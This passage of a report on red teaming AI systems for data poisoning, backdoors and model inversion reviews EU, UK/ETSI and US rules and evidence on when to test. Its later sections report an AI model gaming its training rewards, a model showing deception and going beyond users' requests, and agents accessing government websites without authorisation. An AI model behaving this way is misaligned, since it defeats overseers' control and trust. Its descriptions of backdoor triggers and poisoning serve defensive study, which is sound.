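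If the hospital builds a search tool for its discharge letters, the red team should create embeddings of invented letters and count how many names and diagnoses it can recover from them. Training the embedding model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent this recovery, because the tool computes each embedding directly from the letter after training. The hospital should protect the embeddings as carefully as the letters.

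## What laws and standards require, and at which stage

The hospital has so far chosen its own tests and pass marks, and as of December 2026 the law lets most developers do the same. Some binding rules require adversarial testing in general, and some voluntary documents specifically recommend considering data poisoning and model inversion. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring tests for these attacks, but the relevant articles don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

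### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in steps. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, such as remote biometric identification. An AI system can also be high-risk if it falls under one of the product laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the provider, broadly the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name.

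According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". It doesn't mention model inversion or membership inference, but both would fit under confidentiality attacks.

Article 15 requires defences, and Article 9 requires testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, providers must test "as appropriate, at any time throughout the development process", and always before release. They must set the metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing, as the hospital did with its stopping rules.

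Testing must also ensure that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. Together, the two articles suggest that a provider who needs a defence against poisoning must also test that defence. But they don't prescribe a method, so one provider might train a model on deliberately poisoned data, while another might only check who can upload data and argue that this was enough.

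Only the test before release is unconditional. Article 2(8), in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the Act, excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. If the hospital built a vulnerable prototype and abandoned it, the Act would not apply. If it released the system, it would have to show that its testing had been adequate, which gives developers a reason to test early.

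As evidence, the provider must document its risk management and keep it up to date throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 15 doesn't require the provider to declare an attack success rate.

### When the high-risk rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I.

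If a system is already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Suppose the hospital's X-ray classifier falls under Annex I and goes into service in June 2028. The hospital could keep using it after August without meeting Article 15. The classifier would need new tests if it were retrained on new X-rays, but retraining isn't obviously a change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

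*prEN 18282*, a European standard for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, is still a draft. The scope given in iTeh's catalogue entry repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word, including the phrase "where appropriate". The final standard could make the duty much clearer if it specifies which tests are enough.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act's clearest duty to red team has applied since 2 August 2025. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The law firm Steptoe says the 2026 amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the systemic-risk duties apply to a small number of providers of the most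 advanced models.

Article 55 doesn't mention poisoning or inversion. The testing it requires is meant to find systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that arise from a model's most powerful capabilities and can spread through the products built on it. A backdoor in a model that thousands of companies use might qualify, but the disclosure of one patient's diagnosis almost certainly would not. Data protection law would still apply to that disclosure. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 55 without planting canaries in its training data.

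The article specifies no stage for the tests. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (quoted from Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page). Annex XI requires providers to describe their evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, their internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming (according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

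Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with Article 55. Those who don't sign it must show compliance another way, at least until there is a European standard. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter covers only these advanced models, so the hospital could not sign it for its classifier.

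The code is more specific than the Act about timing. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must decide, both before they continue development and before release, whether the risks they have identified are acceptable. They must keep their records for at least ten years. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

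The code's measures against insiders, such as dishonest employees, include checking training data for signs of tampering, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. This check might miss a web page poisoned by an outsider if the company copied the page accurately. The code also calls for frequent red teaming of network and physical access, which a company could do without attacking the model. Attacks on the model fall under risk evaluation, a separate part of the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must evaluate each risk they identify, and that red teaming is one possible method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps its users. Whether anyone tests for a backdoor therefore depends on whether the provider has identified backdoors as a risk.

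### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it deals with both attacks directly. It applies to ordinary AI systems as well as the most advanced models, and covers developers, the organisations that run the systems and those that control the data. The hospital would be both a developer, because it adapts a model, and an operator. The code probably wouldn't cover a company that only sells other people's models, or academics whose systems will never be put into use.

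The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted a nearly identical text as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline did not apply to developers, who can follow the standard by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to comply, and "should" marks a recommendation. Under ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), developers and operators *shall* analyse threats to their systems, but the analysis *should* cover data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Developers *shall* put every model they release through a security assessment. They *should* use independent testers and check that the model's outputs don't let users reverse-engineer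 private training data. A developer could therefore comply with every requirement without testing for model inversion.

The requirements for record-keeping are firmer. ETSI warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". Developers who use public data *shall* therefore record where it came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The record *should* include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If somebody later reports that a website served poisoned pages during a certain week, the developer can check whether it collected any of them. This helps only after someone has noticed the attack, but it takes far less work than searching the model for an unknown trigger.

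ETSI's provisions cover five phases, from design to end of life. Several of them match the hospital's needs:

- Anyone who plans to use a released model *shall* run its evaluations again, which would apply to the hospital's downloaded language model.
- Developers and operators *shall* review the threats when they add or change a setting, such as one that makes a classifier return confidence scores.
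- Developers *should* treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests.
- Operators *should* search their logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of poisoning.

Both documents use "model inversion" broadly, to mean any attack that infers sensitive information about training data by analysing a model's outputs. That would include getting a language model to reproduce a letter from its training data.

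### Federal guidance in the United States

The guidance from NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is voluntary for private developers. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, described earlier, covers both poisoning and inversion but doesn't require anyone to test for them. More recent posts on the *CAISI Research Blog*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discuss competitions to devise new attacks on AI models and their defences. These posts report research and add no requirements.

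*AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for CISA, treats red teaming as one part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the much older process engineers use to establish that software works and is fit for its purpose. The post defines AI red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems", so the hospital's own staff could not be a red team under this definition. The EU's Annex XI, however, accepts internal testing, and NIST's definition depends on the method rather than on who carries it out.

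Spring and Bawa argue that AI doesn't need a separate testing system, because its supposedly new problems are familiar from other software. Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such faults can appear unpredictably and are hard to reproduce, much like a language model's occasional bad answer.

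The comparison is a good reason to give AI testing to people who already know how to plan tests, record failures and check repairs. It is less helpful for a backdoor, which has no faulty line of code to correct, whereas engineers can eventually trace a race condition to particular lines. Spring and Bawa accept that AI needs different tools and some adaptation, though they don't discuss poisoning or inversion.

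They describe CISA's own work as testing before and after deployment and helping NIST with standards. CISA gives training data more attention in a separate information sheet, *AI Data Security*, which covers risks to data integrity in every phase of a system's life.

### State laws on frontier developers

Three American states have binding laws for companies that build the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

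Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. None of these duties is specific to poisoning or inversion. If an auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own framework, the audit will not cover poisoning unless the framework does.

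### The rules compared

| Instrument | Status and who it covers | Stage of testing | Poisoning and privacy attacks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028; providers of high-risk systems | During development "as appropriate"; always before release | Defences against both "where appropriate"; testing implied | Documented risk management; declared accuracy |
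| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No fixed stage; Recital 114 stresses the period before release | Adversarial testing in general | Evaluation results; description of adversarial testing |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026; large frontier developers | Summary of risk assessments due by release | No specific duty | Published framework and summaries |
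| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027; large frontier developers | Set out in the developer's framework | No specific duty | Published framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027; large frontier developers | Annual audit from 2028 | No specific duty | Independent audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; providers covered by Article 55 | Throughout the life cycle | Check of training data for tampering | Records for at least ten years |
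| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary; developers, operators and data custodians | Before release; again after major updates (recommended) | Both recommended in threat analysis; check for leaked training data recommended | Audit trail; origin of public training data |
| NIST and CISA guidance | Voluntary; any developer | Before and after deployment | Both in NIST's taxonomy; neither in CISA's post on red teaming | None required |

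## Does testing during development work better than testing after release?

Most of these rules leave the timing of tests to the developer, who has to decide how much of a limited budget to spend before release. The evidence on timing is indirect, because the main experiments on poisoning, inversion and extraction measure how well attacks and defences work without comparing testing during development with testing after release. The clearest evidence would come from a trial in which researchers planted the same flaws in two copies of a system and gave two red teams equal budgets, one to test during development and the other after release. The researchers would then compare what each team found and what the repairs cost.

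*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, cites a survey of staff at laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence, in which 98 per cent of respondents agreed that these laboratories should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Their agreement is not evidence that the practice works, and the paper calls for guidelines on whether to test before release, after it or both.

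### Tests that need preparation before training

Some measurements are impossible unless someone prepares for them before training starts. Canaries, which testers have to plant in advance, are the obvious case. Other tests differ in how much a developer can still do later:

| Test | Preparation before training | What is possible after release |
|---|---|---|
| Canary exposure | Plant the invented records | Only a test on a newly trained model |
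| Audit of differential privacy | Plant some invented records and leave others out at random | Only a test on a newly trained model |
| Origin of web data | Record addresses, dates and hashes | Only a check against whatever records exist |
| Share of poison that passes the checks | None | The same test, on a copy of the pipeline |
| Amount of poison the model tolerates | None | The same test, if the developer can afford new training runs |
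| Model inversion | None | The same attack |

This argument supports early preparation more than early testing. Once the hospital has planted its invented patients, the team can try to extract them at any time after training. The hospital could also add canaries to the letters after release and fine-tune a second model on them. But canary scores vary with the details of training, so the result would be only an estimate for the model already in use. The developer of a very large model could rarely afford a second pretraining run for this.

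The argument hardly applies to the pharmacy's face classifier. An inversion attack works the same way just before release as just after, so any advantage of running it early depends on what the hospital could do with the result.

### Undoing a late discovery

No known method reliably removes every backdoor from a trained model, so a developer who finds poisoning late may have to return to a version from before it and repeat the training since then. Anthropic lost only three days of training when it caught a model gaming its rewards partway through a run. If it had noticed only at the end, it would have had to choose between undoing much more training and keeping a model with a known fault.

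Testing during development can still miss poisoned data. The two detectors that Draganov and colleagues tried on their subtler poison caught no more than 6 per cent of it, so a developer who ran those checks could still have needed a new training run. Early checks are more dependable when they control what outsiders can add to the data. The hospital's second radiologist caught 77 of 80 mislabelled X-rays without knowing anything about triggers.

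Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies when it discovers a flaw. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw or replace it, which makes a late discovery less serious. But if a user has already copied a patient's diagnosis out of the letter-writing model, switching the model off won't make the diagnosis private again. That is a good reason to run privacy tests before release even on a hosted model.

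Design choices are also easier to change before other people build on them. During the design stage, the hospital can decide in one meeting that its door system will return only "open" or "stay shut". If it waits two years, and another department has by then built an attendance record that uses the confidence scores, the hospital has to change two systems. Software engineers have long believed that such delays are very expensive.

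### The hundredfold claim

A common rule in software engineering is that a mistake can cost up to 100 times as much to fix late in a project as at the start. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this rule to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works. Boehm had combined 1970s figures from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, which showed costs rising about 100-fold on large projects and much less on small ones.

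The original data points are not public, and for two of the four companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. Later sources often added little evidence. Menzies and colleagues examined one report's table of nine sources for the rising cost of errors and found that only Boehm's book based its figures on real project data, while several others used made-up examples.

Some independent evidence supports each side. At a workshop, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but they supplied no raw data. NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

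Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time by the minute and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The table compares the earliest and latest removal phases with at least 30 defects.

| When the mistake arose | Median time to fix, earliest phase | Median time to fix, latest phase | Ratio |
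|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes (design inspection) | 11 minutes (system test) | 1.1 |
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) | 1.3 |
| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) | 1.6 |

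Only the threefold rise for planning mistakes was statistically significant. But the late figure is higher in every row, and fix times varied so much that the test could easily have missed a modest increase. The study is therefore good evidence against a hundredfold rise in projects of this kind, but weak evidence that delay doesn't increase fix times at all.

The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. They all used the Team Software Process, a method built around frequent reviews. Two of the researchers worked for the organization that developed it. Menzies and colleagues accept that delay may still be expensive on very large or badly run projects.

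Menzies and colleagues' data also stop before delivery, so they can't directly test the cost of a defect that customers find. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also reported steep rises before delivery, up to 100-fold on the larger projects, which should have been visible in their data. This answers the older studies, but the cost of repairs after release remains unmeasured.

### What delay costs in a trained model

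These ratios don't apply directly to AI, because a backdoor in a model can't be removed by correcting a line of code. If the only safe repair is to train the model again, the cost depends on the size of the training run. The hospital could fine-tune its letter-writing model again fairly cheaply, but the company that pretrained the original model might have to repeat months of work.

A similar study for AI would need the hours and computing costs of repairing each flaw, sorted by the stages at which the flaw arose and was found. Companies have published little of this data. Feffer and colleagues examined six public examples of red teaming, and none reported even the full cost of the testing.

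A developer can still make its own estimate. Leaving aside harms that money can't measure, an early check pays for itself on average if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the flaw is present, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the extra cost of finding it late, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose the second radiologist costs the hospital $20,000, the chance of mislabelled X-rays from a hostile contributor is 2 per cent, and the radiologist would catch 96 per cent of them. If late discovery costs an extra $300,000 in retraining and delay, the expected saving is

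0.02 × 0.96 × $300,000 = $5,760

so the check costs more than it saves. If late discovery also means missed diagnoses and legal claims worth another $2 million, L rises to $2.3 million, the expected saving is $44,160 and the check is worth the money. All these figures are invented except the catch rate, which comes from the hypothetical test. The hospital could make a reasonable estimate of L and C, but it would have very little to go on for p.

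### How common the attacks are

Survey figures in a VentureBeat article promoting red teaming throughout development do not reliably fill this gap. The article states that 77 per cent of enterprises have suffered adversarial attacks on their models, and that 41 per cent of those attacks used prompt injection and data poisoning. It gives no source for either number, so readers cannot check who answered, what counted as an attack or how many people took part.

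Figures of this kind wouldn't give us p even if they were accurate. The 41 per cent combines poisoning with prompt injection, which works even on a model trained on clean data. The same article also says OpenAI uses outside red teams from early design onwards, but OpenAI's own account of its campaigns starts with access to an existing model.

Records of real attacks are more useful, and they mostly concern simple tricks. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) describes a commercial system that identifies fraudulent web pages from their appearance. Researchers examined 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred pictures rather than using the mathematical search methods common in research. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for government agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts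 to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else.

These cases support the objection that work on rare attacks can take time away from work on common ones. Someone who wants to open the hospital's pharmacy door is more likely to hold a pharmacist's photograph up to the camera than to poison the training data, so a team with only one week to test should try the photograph first.

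But attacks that are hard to count also matter. A masked face leaves a picture in the log, while successful poisoning may leave nothing that anyone recognises as an attack. Similarly, the web-page study covered only images the system was uncertain about, so an attack that made the system confidently wrong would not have been among the 4,600.

Research on red teaming has had a different imbalance. Feffer and colleagues classified 104 papers by the kind of harm they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaks of private or training data. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. The researchers argue that the disputed harms draw attention away from the agreed ones. But their searches used terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", so they would have missed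 much of the privacy research published under names like "membership inference".

### Systems that keep learning

The best-known real poisoning incidents are evidence against doing all the testing before release. Attackers targeted the chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal while they were in use and still learning from the public. A test of the model at launch could not have included data that arrived afterwards.

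Industrial plants can have the same weakness. Some use a detector that learns normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when they change. Readings drift as equipment ages, so operators often retrain the detector on recent data. NIST cites research in which an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal, so it doesn't raise an alarm during the real attack.

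However, a red team can test for this weakness before release by attacking the learning process as well as the model. For a chatbot like Tay, the team could run an isolated copy, send it a few thousand hostile messages and let it update itself as it would in public. Tay's users needed less than 24 hours to corrupt it, so a monthly test after launch would have come too late. The operator would have needed limits on what the chatbot could learn in a day and someone with authority to switch learning off.

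Every update to a system that keeps learning is another round of training. The hospital should check X-rays that arrive in the third year the same way it checks those in the original dataset. The three incidents show that developers need to keep checking data after launch, though they are too few to estimate how often attacks happen at each stage.

### Changes that cancel an earlier result

Even a model that never learns from its users can change after a test, because a customer may fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor that was dormant during the test. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. If a downloaded model had such a backdoor, the hospital could test the original file thoroughly, see nothing wrong and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own letters.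 The backdoors of Hu and colleagues also barely showed until the model was fine-tuned on clean data.

Later training can also remove a backdoor. Krčo and colleagues planted backdoors in speech models, which turn recordings into text or respond to spoken requests, and fine-tuning on clean data removed them. A tester who reported the original backdoor would have been right at the time but wrong about the released model. Since later training can strengthen, weaken or reveal a backdoor, an early result can overstate or understate the risk after release.

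Moving the test to the end of development solves only part of this problem. The developer's last test still comes before the hospital fine-tunes the model, so the model has to be tested again. The hospital is best placed to do this because it has the final version. It doesn't have the original training data, though, so the developer has to run the tests that require it.

### What testers fail to imagine

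Users do things that testers never thought of. Majumdar and colleagues argue for red teaming from a project's first day, but they concede that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem. They recommend continued monitoring after release.

Part of the difference is simply volume. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 requests. A team that sends 3,000 requests has only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it:

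1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

A million user requests would trigger the fault about ten times. A developer could limit the damage by releasing the model to a small group first and looking closely at what goes wrong.

More testing helps much less when the trigger is secret. In their main experiment, Krčo and colleagues used the actor Judi Dench's voice as the trigger, working with two minutes of her real speech and computer-generated imitations. One model, OpenAI's Whisper-medium, replaced her words with a planted phrase in 90.2 per cent of new recordings on average, but did so for other speakers only 1.7 per cent of the time. Testers without recordings of Dench would have had little chance of finding the backdoor.

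Ordinary users might not find it either. A million recordings of other people would reveal almost nothing, so Dench herself would have to use the system and notice the change. That would be easy if her words turned into "I am hacked", but the researchers also tried a version that reversed a sentence's meaning by adding or removing "not", which a busy reader could easily miss.

Real use is good at exposing frequent, visible accidental faults, but much worse at exposing hidden backdoors or leaks that only the attacker sees. The attacker has a reason to keep quiet about both, so a developer who waits for complaints may never hear of them.

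### When testing is theatre

Testing at any stage is useless if nobody acts on the results. Feffer and colleagues warn that companies and regulators who present red teaming as the answer to every AI risk come close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. Bullwinkel and colleagues, drawing on Microsoft's experience, also acknowledge that many people doubt how well current AI red teaming works.

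Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises, which tested Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the group of models at DEF CON. Testers found harmful or risky behaviour in all six, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release a model. The developers proposed or made changes, but often published too little for outsiders to judge whether the changes had worked.

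Time limits also affected what some testers looked for. Recruits from crowdworking websites and live events had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to topics where harmful answers were easy to get. A poisoning test would not fit into such a session, but in two of the examples, testing continued for six or seven months before release.

The criticism is limited because its six examples came from public reports, and companies may do more in private. Feffer and colleagues also found that in every example, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They mainly criticise vague goals and a lack of follow-up, which a developer can fix.

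Starting earlier may help, because a team that reports a flaw a week before launch is asking managers to miss an announced date and write off money already spent. But an early workshop achieves nothing if the hospital's red team lists ten forbidden outcomes at the start of the project and nobody looks at the list again.

Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants to sell the product, while outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it. The hospital's stopping rules partly address this problem because the hospital sets the limits before anyone knows the results. The rules work only if the medical director is willing to apply them when a result is inconvenient.

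### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back for instructions.

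NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model. In both accounts, safety concerns stopped the planned launch of a nearly finished product, which had not happened in any of the six earlier examples. This is good evidence against the claim that red teaming never stops a release, although one case can't show how often it does.

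This case is much weaker evidence for testing throughout development. OpenAI acted about as late as it could without releasing the model, after paying for the training. The public statements don't show whether anyone saw the same behaviour in earlier versions, or whether an earlier test would have made the problem cheaper to fix. If the model had gone on sale, OpenAI could still have withdrawn it from its own servers, but users would already have been exposed to it.

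A decision from the week before is more relevant to development because it interrupted training. NPR reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Because the pause followed these incidents, it doesn't show that a planned test at an earlier stage would have found the problem first.

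On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision on Astra, it also proposed moving some of the checks into training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about a system's risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

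A requirement like this would let someone stop a flawed run before it used up the rest of its budget. How much it helped against data poisoning and privacy leaks would depend on what the documentation had to cover. The faults Jain described in Astra were deception and overstepping instructions, and a model that passed tests for both could still contain a backdoor or reveal a patient's record.
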